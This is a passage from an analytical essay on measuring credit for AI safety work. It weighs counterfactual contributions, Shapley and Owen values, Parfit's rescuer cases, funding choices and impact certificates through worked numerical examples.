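These results are a limited guide to AI safety. The scientists in the 2019 study died at a median age of 61, so the study shows the effect of losing their later work, not of their never having started. It also measured published papers rather than harm avoided. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields structured differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics with its huge teams. Most life scientists work in small, fairly independent subfields that outsiders can enter. An outsider can't easily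 replace a safety researcher whose work depends on access to one company's unreleased models.

### Removing a whole movement

Some disputes about credit concern the whole AI safety community, meaning the researchers, writers and donors who worried about dangerous AI before most people did. The researcher David Manheim has imagined a history without it. In this story, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exist.

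In Manheim's story, the main technical advances still happen, but more slowly. Large technology companies build language models as dull office software, which begins to take over back-office work in 2025. Few people talk about catastrophe, and there is little demand for training models on human preferences. Then the companies notice that larger models work much better. By 2027 they have better chips and plenty of money, so they catch up quickly, but with far weaker safety habits. Manheim says that his story isn't evidence, and that the usual account, in which AI develops more slowly without the companies missing from his story and there is more time to make it safe, is also only a story.

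The same question came up in a 2026 dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) apologised for dismissing their worries about AI in 2015, while working as a journalist. Matthews, who now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, credited people who took the danger seriously early on with very influential work, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

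A sceptical reader asked whether any of these safety improvements would have been missing without the people credited with them. Companies might have paid for interpretability research anyway, because they want reliable products and their customers dislike systems they can't understand. Governments might have set up safety institutes because of deepfakes and job losses. Films such as *The Terminator* had already made the idea of dangerous AI familiar.

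Defenders replied with a list of achievements, including better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training programmes for new researchers. They argued that some of these would not have happened otherwise and that getting the rest earlier was still valuable. Another participant objected that the list didn't answer the sceptic, who had asked what difference the achievements made and whether they would have happened anyway. The objection is fair, but the sceptic hadn't shown that companies would have done the work anyway. A commercial motive makes it plausible that somebody would have started interpretability research eventually, but it doesn't establish when they would have started or how much they would have done.

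One reply did point to something testable, that some companies' interpretability papers attract many more citations than others'. If commercial incentives explained everything, companies selling similar products should do similar amounts of this research. Large differences would suggest that it matters who founded a company and who works there. But citations are a poor measure of safety, and a few companies are too small a sample to separate the effect of the founders' beliefs from that of other differences between the companies.

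A more serious charge is that the movement made AI more dangerous by speeding it up. Henryaj argues that people worried about AI helped develop two things that the AI boom depended on. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made chatbots useful, though its effect on the pace of AI is disputed. The other was the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and so made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Henryaj also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI, in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed to train a far larger model on 10,000 chips while many colleagues had doubts. Henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

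Defenders of the founders usually reply that somebody else would soon have done the same. Hao's reporting suggests that rivals were not about to, since she concluded that no other company invested comparable sums in scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could be profitable. But this shows only that rivals had not started, and cheaper chips might have led them to invest a year or a decade later.

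Another reply is that a later start would have been more dangerous, because companies would have had a large stock of powerful chips and could have made a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, guessed in hindsight that avoiding such a leap was worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Manheim's story ends with a leap of this kind. However, the AI boom increased demand for chips, so without it companies might have had fewer chips available for such a leap.

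A rough formula shows how much depends on these guesses:

net reduction in risk = s − (a × d) + j

Here *s* is the risk removed by safety work that nobody else would have done, *d* is how many years sooner powerful AI arrived because of the movement, *a* is the risk added by each lost year of preparation, and *j* is the risk avoided by not having a sudden leap later. Suppose *s* is 4 percentage points, *a* is 2 and *j* is zero. If the movement brought AI forward by one year, it reduced the risk by 2 points. If it brought AI forward by three years, it increased the risk by 2 points. If *j* is 3 points instead of zero, the movement reduced the risk by 1 point even with the three-year speed-up.

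Rivals' budgets and plans can give a rough idea of *d*. Nobody has comparable evidence for *a*, which depends on how people would have used the extra years, or for *j*, which depends on a leap that never happened. The value of *s* depends on whether someone else would have raised the alarm once chatbots became impressive. Methods based on staggered adoption or sudden deaths don't work here because they need similar cases without the influence under study, and this movement has influenced all the leading Western AI companies to some degree. A confident conclusion in either direction therefore rests mostly on assumptions about *a*, *j* and *s*.

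The result also depends on whom the critic removes. In Hao's account, other leaders at OpenAI backed Amodei's plan, so OpenAI might have trained the larger model without him. Removing everyone who shared that outlook could have delayed the model by years. Sempere describes an extreme version, in which ten people each release a copy of a harmful model and the first release does all the damage. The damage would still have happened if any one of them had held back, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, although there would have been no damage if all ten had held back. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each scores 1/10, because nine others would have to hold back before one person's choice determined whether the damage happened.

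## Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The with-and-without comparison gives R, L and G credit for 160 incidents when together they avoided 100, because it treats each contributor as the last to arrive. The Shapley value instead averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

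### The calculation

Three contributors can arrive in six orders. In each order, a contributor's score is the amount the coalition value rises when it joins. If the order is R, L, G, the test (R) scores 0 because it achieves nothing by itself, L scores 80 for raising the total from 0 to 80, and G scores 20 for raising it from 80 to 100.

| Order of arrival | R adds | L adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
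| R, L, G | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| R, G, L | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| L, R, G | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| L, G, R | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| G, R, L | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| G, L, R | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 63.3 | 13.3 |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding. L gets the most because nothing improves until it arrives. R and G each come before L in half of the orders, and add nothing when they do.

With more contributors the list of orders soon becomes unmanageable, so the usual formula groups the orders by who has already arrived. Let *n* be the number of contributors, *S* any set of them that leaves out contributor *i*, *s* the number of members in *S*, and *v* the coalition value. Then

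Shapley value of *i* = the sum, over every such *S*, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. There are n! orders altogether. The members of *S* can arrive before *i* in s! ways, and everyone else can arrive after *i* in (n − s − 1)! ways, so the fraction is the share of orders in which *i* finds exactly *S* already there. R finds L alone in one order out of six, and finds both L and G in two out of six:

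R = (1/6 × 60) + (2/6 × 40) = 23.3

R adds nothing when it comes first or finds only G.

### The four axioms

Plenty of other rules would divide 100 incidents among three contributors. The main argument for this one is a proof that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the whole improvement.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who would add the same amount to every set of the others get the same value.
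- *Null player*: a contributor who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if an evaluator adds two improvements together, each contributor's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 incidents were privacy leaks and 70 were dangerous medical advice. Because the Shapley value is additive, an evaluator who divides the credit for each kind separately and adds up the results will get the same answer as one who divides the credit for all 100 at once.

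Sempere mistakenly describes this axiom as "order indifference", meaning that it doesn't matter who comes first. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, writes the axiom as φ(v + u) = φ(v) + φ(u), where *v* and *u* are two separate games, and this doesn't involve the order of arrival. A rule can be additive and still depend entirely on order. Suppose an evaluator credits each contributor with what it added when it actually arrived. If the order was R, L, G, the scores are 0, 80 and 20. This rule is additive because what a contributor added to two improvements together is the sum of what it added to each. The rule is also efficient and gives null players nothing.

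This rule breaks the symmetry axiom. In Sempere's example of the two donors, it gives all 15 units of benefit to whoever pays second, so a donor can take all the credit by waiting. Symmetry prevents this because the two donations are interchangeable. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a more general theorem by Robert Weber. The theorem covers rules that satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, and that never give anyone a negative value when extra contributors can't make things worse. Every such rule is an average over orders of arrival, though some orders may count for more than others. Adding symmetry leaves only the Shapley value. Anyone who thinks order should matter therefore has to give up symmetry but can keep additivity.

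The null player axiom doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere also suggests that it does. Splitting the total equally among everyone on the list satisfies the other three but rewards a bystander who did nothing. *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012) cites examples of rules that satisfy any three of the axioms but not the fourth. The confusion may come from Shapley's original list, which had only three axioms because his version of efficiency already ruled out credit for null players.

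### Choosing the list of contributors

Suppose that an evaluator looks more closely at the developer and finds that L is really two teams, one that retrains the model and one that deploys it, and that neither can achieve anything without the other. There are now four contributors and 24 orders. R adds something only if it arrives after both teams. It finds the two teams without G in 2 of the 24 orders, and finds everyone else already there in 6:

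R = (2/24 × 60) + (6/24 × 40) = 15

The same calculation gives G 8.3 and each of the developer's teams 38.3, so the developer's total rises from 63.3 to 76.7. R and G together lose 13.3 incidents' worth of credit because the developer is now counted as separate teams, even though nobody's work has changed.

This happens because the Shapley value divides every joint gain equally among all the contributors needed to produce it. R and L together avoid 60 more incidents than they would separately. R gets half of that gain (30) when L is one contributor, and a third (20) when L is two. A deduction for the overlap between R and G lowers these to 23.3 and 15. The university can likewise raise its total from 23.3 to 30 by listing the author of the test and the laboratory that ran it as two indispensable contributors, if L still counts as one.

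Splitting a contributor can also reduce its total credit. If either of the developer's teams could have done the whole job alone, listing them separately would cut their combined value from 63.3 to 50, because each could replace the other.

Sempere noticed this effect in an example about vaccination. An Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state and the charity are the only two contributors, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the state counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000.

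The same weakness could cost people money in the market for AI training data. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, describe a "shell company attack", in which a supplier divides its data among subsidiaries to raise its total payment. They add an axiom that a group's value must not depend on how anyone else is grouped, and prove that only one rule meets all their requirements: calculate a Shapley value for every data point and add up the values in each group. This works for data because everyone can agree on what a data point is. Safety work has no such natural unit, so the shares would depend on whether we counted people, teams, papers or hours. Shapley showed, in a model of small landowners who pool their fields, that splitting players who are already small hardly changes the results, but L isn't small, because the whole improvement depends on it.

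An evaluator also has to decide what to do about people who would have stepped in. Suppose that a second university had an equally good test ready, but shelved it when R published. R's value then depends on how the evaluator treats the second university:

| Treatment of the second university | R's value |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 23.3 |
| List it as a contributor | 8.3 |
| Assume it would have published anyway | 0 |

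The second university also gets 8.3 if it is on the list, for a test that nobody used. Similarly, in Sempere's example of a job with seven qualified applicants, the formula gives the employer 87.5 of the 100 units of benefit and each applicant about 1.8, including the six who never did the job. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six applicants.) A statement like "the university deserves 23% of the credit" therefore means little until the evaluator says who else was on the list.

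### Groups chosen in advance

One remedy for splitting is the *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. The evaluator first sorts the contributors into groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains the calculation as two steps, in which the groups divide the total as if each were one contributor, and each group then divides its share among its members. This is the same as averaging over only the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively.

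If the developer's two teams form one group, while R and G each stand alone, R goes back to 23.3 and G to 13.3. The teams get 31.7 each, which adds up to L's original 63.3. A group's members together get what the group would get as a single contributor, which *Necessary players and values* (2024) calls the quotient game property. So a developer can't gain by naming more of its teams, as long as they all stay in its group.

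But somebody still has to choose the groups, and that choice changes the results too. If an evaluator groups R and G as outside critics of the company, R gets 25, G gets 15 and L gets 60. If the evaluator groups R and L as the technical contributors, R gets 25, L gets 65 and G gets 10. The Owen value applies symmetry between groups as well as within them, so a department of fifty people and a lone researcher get the same if they would add the same amounts. The method is most convincing when the groups already exist for some other reason, as legal entities do, and when everyone accepts them before seeing the figures.

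### Where the coalition values come from

The formula needs a value for every possible coalition of contributors, including the empty one. With *n* contributors there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so three contributors form 8, ten form 1,024 and twenty form more than a million.

Sometimes an evaluator has fewer values to estimate because some contributors are interchangeable. Shapley gives the example of a landowner and several peasants who are equally good workers. Nothing grows without the landowner's field, so the harvest depends only on whether the landowner takes part and how many peasants do. The same reasoning applies to a developer working with nine equally good outside testers. These ten contributors can form 1,024 sets, but if nothing improves without the developer, the evaluator has to estimate only ten numbers, one for the developer alone and one for the developer with each possible number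 of testers from one to nine.

An evaluator who can work out any coalition's value, but doesn't have time to work out all of them, can get a good approximation by drawing orders of arrival at random and averaging what each contributor adds. In the six orders above, R's additions have a standard deviation of about 24. An average over 100 random orders would typically differ from R's Shapley value by about 2.4 incidents, and an average over 10,000 by about 0.24. Researchers who study training data use this kind of sampling because they can retrain a model on any subset of the data and measure the result.

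Sampling reduces the amount of calculation, but it can't show what would have happened in a world that nobody can recreate. Even in the invented example, seven of the eight coalition values describe such worlds. The weights make this problem worse because, for each contributor, the formula gives the same total weight to each size of set. The small sets, which are furthest from anything that happened, therefore count as much as the large ones.

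The problem arises even with data. Lee, Tang and colleagues note in their work on groups that a large language model trained on only a few examples produces nothing meaningful, so the value of a very small dataset may be undefined. Some researchers replace undefined values with zeros or random numbers, which can seriously distort the results.

These values depend on guesses, such as the figure of 20 for L alone. If the evaluator accepts a claim by the developer that it would have avoided 50 incidents without outside help, L's value rises from 63.3 to 73.3, while R falls to 18.3 and G to 8.3. If L alone would have achieved nothing, L gets 56.7, R gets 26.7 and G gets 16.7. The developer knows more than anyone about what it would have done by itself, but it also has the most to gain from a high estimate. An honest evaluator would therefore report the range, which for G is 8.3 to 16.7. Late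 adopters and simultaneous discoveries can help to estimate what would have happened without one contributor, but there is rarely such evidence about what would have happened without most of the contributors.

### Contributors who do harm

The Shapley value can be negative. In Sempere's example, ten people release the same model, GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage, valued at −10 million units. Each person comes first in a tenth of the possible orders, adding −10 million in those and nothing in the rest. Each therefore gets −1 million, and the ten values add up to the total damage.

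Some contributors do harm in certain company and good in other company. Suppose that a researcher publishes a flaw in a chatbot together with working instructions for exploiting it. If the developer did nothing, there would be 30 more incidents a month, so the coalition value of the researcher alone is −30. The developer alone would avoid 20 incidents, and the two together avoid 80. The researcher's value is the average of what they add when they come first (−30) and when they come second (60):

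researcher = (−30 + 60) / 2 = 15

The developer gets the other 65. If publication without a repair would have been harmless, the researcher would have got 30 and the developer 50. The researcher therefore loses half their credit because of harm that never happened. Some people will find this fair, since publishing the instructions was a gamble, while others will think it absurd to penalise someone for incidents that the developer prevented.

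### Should worlds that never existed count?

Sempere argues for the Shapley value on the grounds that it avoids the oddest results of the with-and-without comparison. It gives the two donors 7.5 units each, and it gives Newton and Leibniz each half the credit for calculus.

Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a similar argument about vaccines. Western regulators approved three good Covid vaccines, from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna, at around the same time. Judged separately, each seems to have added little, as with Newton and Leibniz, yet together the vaccines were worth a great deal. Manheim compares this way of judging to long-sightedness, because it overlooks the other contributors close by, and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation. The uniqueness proof supports a weaker claim, that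 people who accept all four axioms, the same list of contributors and the same coalition values must also accept the same division of credit. People can reasonably reject any of those premises. Manheim concedes part of this in a footnote, which says that someone must first decide whether to credit individuals or groups.

Readers of the essay objected that the method gives weight to coalitions that had no chance of forming. One gave the example of a bystander who pushes trained paramedics aside and revives the patient but damages the patient's spine. If a full recovery is worth 100 and survival with the injury is worth 60, the paramedics alone would have achieved 100 and the bystander alone 60, while the result with both present was 60. The bystander adds 60 when counted first and −40 when counted second, an average of 10. The Shapley value gives positive credit to someone who made the outcome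 worse by 40, because it includes the case in which no paramedics came.

Manheim agreed that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for deciding what to do, and edited the essay. The critic accepted that the value might still be a reasonable way to assign credit afterwards. This seems too generous, since giving the bystander a score of +10 is just as strange when assessing past conduct.

A better reply is to average only over the orders that could have happened. Faigle and Kern published this idea in 1992, and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops it. The paramedics were already at the scene, so they come first in the only feasible order. They get 100 and the bystander gets −40. The same approach handles copying. If a second university copied R's test, the ordinary Shapley value would give the two universities 8.3 each, because their tests are interchangeable.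 Counting only the orders in which R comes before its copier would give R 16.7 and the copier nothing.

However, deciding which orders are feasible can change the result more than anything else in the calculation:

| Orders that count | R | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 23.3 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| R before G | 20.0 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| L first | 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| L last | 0 | 100 | 0 |

There is an argument for every row. G may have put pressure on the developer only because of R's published test, in which case R had to come before G. A critic of the company could argue that L must come first, since nobody can test a chatbot before a developer has built it. The company could answer that the credit is for making the chatbot safer, and that L came last because it decided to repair the chatbot only after R and G had acted. With the same eight coalition values, L gets a fifth of the credit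 under the critic's assumption and all of it under the company's.

Evaluators can also give doubtful orders less weight without excluding them. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that the weights can reflect what people know about causes and effects. Lee, Tang and colleagues allow for conflicting evidence about who should come before whom. They acknowledge that the weights express the evaluator's preferences. Because the method is "not a one-button operation", they recommend reporting how the values change with the weights.

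Defenders of the ordinary Shapley value can reply that its most attractive results depend on imaginary worlds. Newton gets half the credit for calculus only because, in one of the two orders, he arrives before Leibniz. The with-and-without comparison also imagines a world, one where a single contributor is missing. Nobody's contribution can be measured by considering only the real world. But some imaginary worlds are much easier to describe than others. Historians can say quite a lot about mathematics without Leibniz, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a government tester to press for repairs to a chatbot that has no developer.

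## Using credit estimates to decide what to fund

Sempere recommends using the Shapley value to choose what to do next as well as to divide past credit. Sempere's main argument uses an example with twenty people. They can all join one project that is worth 100 units of benefit but fails if anyone stays out, or each can work alone on something worth 10. Each person's counterfactual contribution to the joint project is 100, so people who maximize their counterfactual contribution will join it. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so people who maximize their Shapley value would work alone and produce 200 units in total instead of 100.

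Something similar may happen in science. *Scientific Teamwork*, an article from the American economics research organisation NBER, considers what would happen if credit for a paper's citations were split equally among its authors. Joining a team of more than three would then, on average, have been a bad choice for the scientists in the data, yet they kept doing it. One plausible explanation is that readers give each coauthor more than an equal share.

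Sempere concludes too quickly that all twenty would join. A person who joins adds 100 if the other nineteen also join and nothing if even one doesn't, while working alone adds 10 for certain. Joining is therefore better only if the chance that all nineteen others join is above 10%. If they decide independently, each has to be about 89% likely to join. People who expect the others to work alone will work alone too. Choosing by the difference each option makes can therefore keep a group in the worse arrangement, but it doesn't by itself lead them there.

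*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a discussion of a two-donor version of the same problem. A defender of counterfactual reasoning replied that people who care about the difference they make already have a reason to coordinate. Anyone who persuades the other nineteen to work separately raises the total by 100. A critic agreed in theory but said that organisations leave such possibilities out when they calculate their own impact.

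### Parfit's trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described two cases in which people die needlessly if rescuers choose the option that gives them the largest share of the credit. In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Five people are available, but one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. Dividing the hundred lives equally gives each rescuer a share of 20 if five go to the mine and 25 if only four go. Both exceed ten, so a rescuer who went by shares would choose the mine. The ten people elsewhere would then die, even though the other four rescuers could have raised the lift alone.

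In the second case, there are only four rescuers, saving the hundred miners takes all four, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere instead. That rescuer's share of the credit for saving the miners is 25 lives, so a rescuer who chose by comparing shares would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners would die.

Parfit tries to fix the share view by adding the rescuer's effect on everyone else's share. In the first case, the fifth rescuer lowers the shares of four others by 5 each, which leaves 20 − 20 = 0. In the second, the fourth rescuer raises the shares of three others from nothing to 25 each, which makes 25 + 75 = 100. The adjusted figure is the rescuer's counterfactual contribution rather than a share, and it gives the right answer in both cases.

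Parfit also imagines someone who can save either J's life or K's arm. This person knows that somebody else will certainly save J but nobody else can help K, so they should save K's arm. Similarly, a safety funder who knows that another funder will pay for an important evaluation may do more good by supporting a modest project that nobody else will fund.

But Parfit thought that people should also consider the effects of what they do together. In a case like Mackie's firing squad, where either of two shots would have killed, both shooters act wrongly because together they kill. Likewise, people can have reason to join in acts that together do good, even when no single act adds anything. So the twenty people have a reason to consider what they could achieve as a group.

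A defender of the Shapley value can reply that Parfit's simple shares leave out what the rescuer could do elsewhere. If the coalition values include this, then in the second case any group that contains the rescuer but not all four people is worth 50 lives. The rescuer's Shapley value is then 62.5 lives at the mine and 50 elsewhere. In the first case, the same method gives 26 at the mine and 28 elsewhere. The higher value now matches the right choice in both cases, but this doesn't help the rescuer choose. Each member's Shapley value includes 1/*n* of the full group's value, where *n* is the number of members, so if the other coalition values stay the same, the choice that saves more people in total always gives the rescuer a larger Shapley value. The rescuer must already know which choice that is to do the calculation.

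### Does maximising each Shapley value maximise the total?

Sempere offers an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. The proof treats every dollar as a separate agent. Dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next highest, until the money runs out. Sempere argues that real donors, who each control many dollars, would distribute them the same way because the order of contributions doesn't matter.

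Neither step works. The first fails because a dollar has no fixed Shapley value in each project; its value depends on where the other dollars go. The second fails because the results depend on whether the agents are donors or single dollars. Splitting a contributor changes the results, as it did when the developer's team L became two teams.

The conclusion is also false in simple cases. Suppose two funders have one grant each. A safety test worth 100 needs one grant, and a second would add nothing. A training course worth 40 also needs one. If both fund the test, each has a Shapley value of 50, so neither will switch to the course for 40. The total is then 100 instead of 140. A funder who asked what difference the second grant made would see that it made none and would fund the course instead.

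Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, analyse a large class of such games, in which self-interested agents choose what to work on and a rule divides the benefits among them. If the rule gives each agent their counterfactual contribution, the best overall arrangement is always an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. Under the Shapley value, an equilibrium always exists, but it may not be the best arrangement. Even with counterfactual contributions, a worse equilibrium may exist alongside the best one, as it does for the twenty people. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues add that calculating a counterfactual contribution takes only two coalition values, usually far fewer than a Shapley value needs.

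### Leverage and funging

A grant can also change what other funders do. *Leverage* means drawing in other people's money, and *funging*, from "fungible", means displacing it. The earlier examples about the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which come from the essay on agents acting in concert, show one of each. AMF's $1 million for bed nets draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation in one and displaces $500,000 from Britain's aid ministry in the other. Sempere calculates both measures, in dollars' worth of nets, with the other funder's alternative half as valuable:

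| | Leverage (Gates) | Funging (aid ministry) |
|---|---|---|
| AMF's counterfactual contribution | $1,200,000 | $750,000 |
| AMF's Shapley value | $1,100,000 | $875,000 |
| Other funder's counterfactual contribution | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Other funder's Shapley value | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Total benefit | $1,400,000 | $1,250,000 |

The Shapley value splits the gain from leverage, and the loss from funging, equally between the two funders. That may be a fair way to share credit, but it can mislead AMF about what to fund. Suppose that, in the leverage case, AMF could instead spend its million on another project worth $1.15 million of nets. Gates would then go back to its own alternative, worth $200,000, for a total of $1.35 million. Nets are better, at $1.4 million, but AMF's Shapley value for them is lower than $1.15 million, so AMF would choose the other project if it went by Shapley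 values.

With funging, Shapley values cause the opposite error. If AMF's alternative is worth $800,000, choosing it leaves the ministry to buy $500,000 of nets, for a total of $1.3 million, compared with $1.25 million if AMF buys nets. But AMF would keep buying nets if it went by its Shapley value of $875,000, which is more than the alternative is worth. Choosing by counterfactual contribution leads to the better option in both cases.

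That figure's accuracy depends on how well AMF predicts the other funder's reaction. If AMF assumes that everyone else would have spent the same amount anyway, it will calculate its contribution as $1 million in both cases, which leaves out leverage and funging. The essay warns against this mistake.

Predicting other funders becomes harder when they can also predict you. In Sempere's example of two donors, a joint project is worth 15 units and each donor could achieve 10 alone. If Bob has already paid his half and can't get it back, Alice should complete the project, because doing so adds 15 units and her alternative adds only 10. This holds even though her share of the credit is 7.5. But if Bob knows that she reasons this way, he can pay early for his favourite projects every year and rely on her to finish them. Funders who deal with each other regularly therefore have good reason to agree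 in advance who pays for what. Shapley values might be a sensible starting point for negotiating how to divide the costs, which is a separate question from what a grant will achieve.

### When benefits arrive all at once

Funders usually compare benefit per dollar, and a contributor with a small share of the credit can do very well on that measure. In Sempere's vaccination example, the Indian state spends $60 million and the charity spends $100,000 on reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 of the 3.5 million vaccinations, which works out at $0.40 each, compared with $18.46 for the state. But these figures are averages of past results. Giving the charity more money might achieve less per dollar, because the next $100,000 of reminders might go to families who have already ignored them.

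Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object to a common version of this reasoning, which they call "myopic marginalism". Charity evaluators work out what past donations achieved per dollar and predict that the next dollar will achieve about the same. This is reasonable if benefits build up smoothly, as they do with bed nets, but it fails if benefits are "lumpy". In one of their examples, a farmer has to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who predicted the second worker's effect from the first's would never hire anyone.

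Social change often depends on reaching a threshold. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Before then, anyone who measured the benefit of persuading one more family would have found none. A campaign for an AI law may look equally useless until the law passes.

The usual reply is to multiply the benefit by the chance of being the contribution that tips the balance. Parfit notes that when people don't know how many others will contribute to something with a threshold, each contribution gives others an *expected* benefit. The essay on agents acting in concert applies this to voting. If one candidate would do $10 billion more good than the other, and a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the vote is worth $1,000 on average. (The essay also claims that going by shares would make a vote worth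 a fraction of a cent, but it gets this figure by multiplying a voter's share by the chance of being decisive. A commenter rightly objected to using both.)

The same method works for a campaign. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units and the campaign has raised $2 million without result. A funder thinks the campaign will succeed once its total funding reaches some level between $2 million and $5 million, with every level equally likely, and expects no other donors. Another $100,000 then has a 1 in 30 chance of being enough, so it is worth about 33 units, even though the first $2 million achieved nothing. If the upper limit is $12 million, the chance falls to 1 in 100 and the value to 10 units.

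Côté and Steuwer answer that nobody knows these limits, because past campaigns are few and conditions differ from place to place. Without knowing the limits, it is also impossible to use the Shapley value, which could otherwise handle lumpy benefits. They allow exceptions such as a water treatment plant, where engineers can estimate how much money it takes before any clean water flows.

Côté and Steuwer accept that a cautious donor may fund only projects with measurable results, but deny that every donor has to. A method that cannot detect lumpy benefits gives no reason to think they are small. And if all donors are always cautious, they will keep passing over aims such as justice and liberty for aims that are easier to measure. This is a good argument against dismissing a campaign for its low past returns, but it doesn't help a funder tell a promising campaign from a hopeless one. Côté and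 Steuwer themselves cite research in which up to 75% of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. Even a rough range like the one above has some use, since it makes the funder state how close to success the campaign would have to be.

### Paying for credit afterwards

Funders can also deal with uncertainty by waiting to see a project's results before paying for it, which is called *retroactive funding*. Since most projects need money before then, investors can pay the early costs in return for *impact certificates*, which are tradable claims to a project's credit.

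Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, gives the example of an investor, Ivan, who pays $3,000 for half the certificates in a forecasting project. The project later helps hospitals prepare for a pandemic, and a foundation decides that the project's impact was worth $18,000. The foundation buys Ivan's half for $9,000, so he makes a profit of $6,000, which Manifund's rules allow him to use only for charity. In theory, investors like Ivan have a reason to look for good projects that a foundation would miss, and they bear the loss if they choose badly.

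The trials have been small. In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran an "impact purchase" that received eight submissions in its first round. According to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), they bought 50% of a blog post about donation matching for $600 and 3% of the organising of a series of parties for $400. Those prices value the post at $1,200 and the organising at about $13,300, though the buyers stressed that their evaluations were rough. Kuhn, who wrote the post, told readers to count it as only half as good a deed as before, since the buyers now owned the other half. By the last round, the buyers had spent $5,000 of a planned $10,000. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) describes a simpler process in which sellers needed only a one-sentence description and a price.

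A later trial added investors. *Impact market mini grants results*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes 18 forecasting projects that competed for at least $20,000 in retroactive grants. Some collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others ended up worth far more than investors had predicted. This suggests that investors found it hard to pick winners, although the final values were based on the opinions of five judges, not a direct measure of impact. In Alexander's 2024 round, impact certificates were secondary to ordinary grants. *Manifund Q1 Retro* reports that 33 projects received $1.35 million directly and that the other applicants could join an impact market.

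Investors in these markets bet on what the final funder will *think* a project achieved, as the blog post *Manifund prediction markets but charity* points out. Founders and investors can therefore profit from an exaggerated account of a project as well as from a better project. *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, a proposal on Manifund's site, warns that existing schemes struggle to verify outcomes and that paying for fraudulent or outlandish claims could discredit those schemes.

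Sellers can also overcharge without lying. Suppose a funder offers $1,000 for each harmful incident that the university group R, the developer's team L and the government tester G together avoided in one month. If each charges for its counterfactual contribution, the funder pays $160,000 for an improvement worth $100,000. Paying by Shapley value limits the total to $100,000, but gives each seller a reason to dispute the coalition values. For example, L would earn another $10,000 by persuading the funder that L alone could have avoided 50 incidents.

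Shapley payments can also be too low to cover the cost of useful work. R would receive about $23,300. If its test cost $30,000, R would lose money by producing it, even though there would be 40 more incidents without the test and preventing them is worth $40,000 to the funder. An ordinary grant that covers R's costs in advance avoids this problem.

Retroactive funding is especially risky for projects that could do serious harm. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding*, a guide from a project that develops impact certificates, advises against it for such projects because an open market has no way to penalise people afterwards. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 200 units of harm. On average it does 50 units of net harm, but an investor gets paid if it goes well and loses only the original stake if it goes badly. Some AI safety research may carry this risk, since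 critics argue that work on human feedback and scaling laws also helped speed up AI development.

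## Contribution analysis: testing a claim to have helped

Contribution analysis checks each link between a contributor's work and the outcome. Unlike counterfactual contributions and Shapley values, it doesn't need figures for scenarios nobody observed. The evaluator John Mayne introduced it in 1999. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of 53 publications, reports that Mayne first wanted to help public managers use their existing monitoring data to give a believable account of their results. By 2011 he was presenting it as a way to judge cause and effect in complex programmes, where many causes act together and a control group is often impossible.

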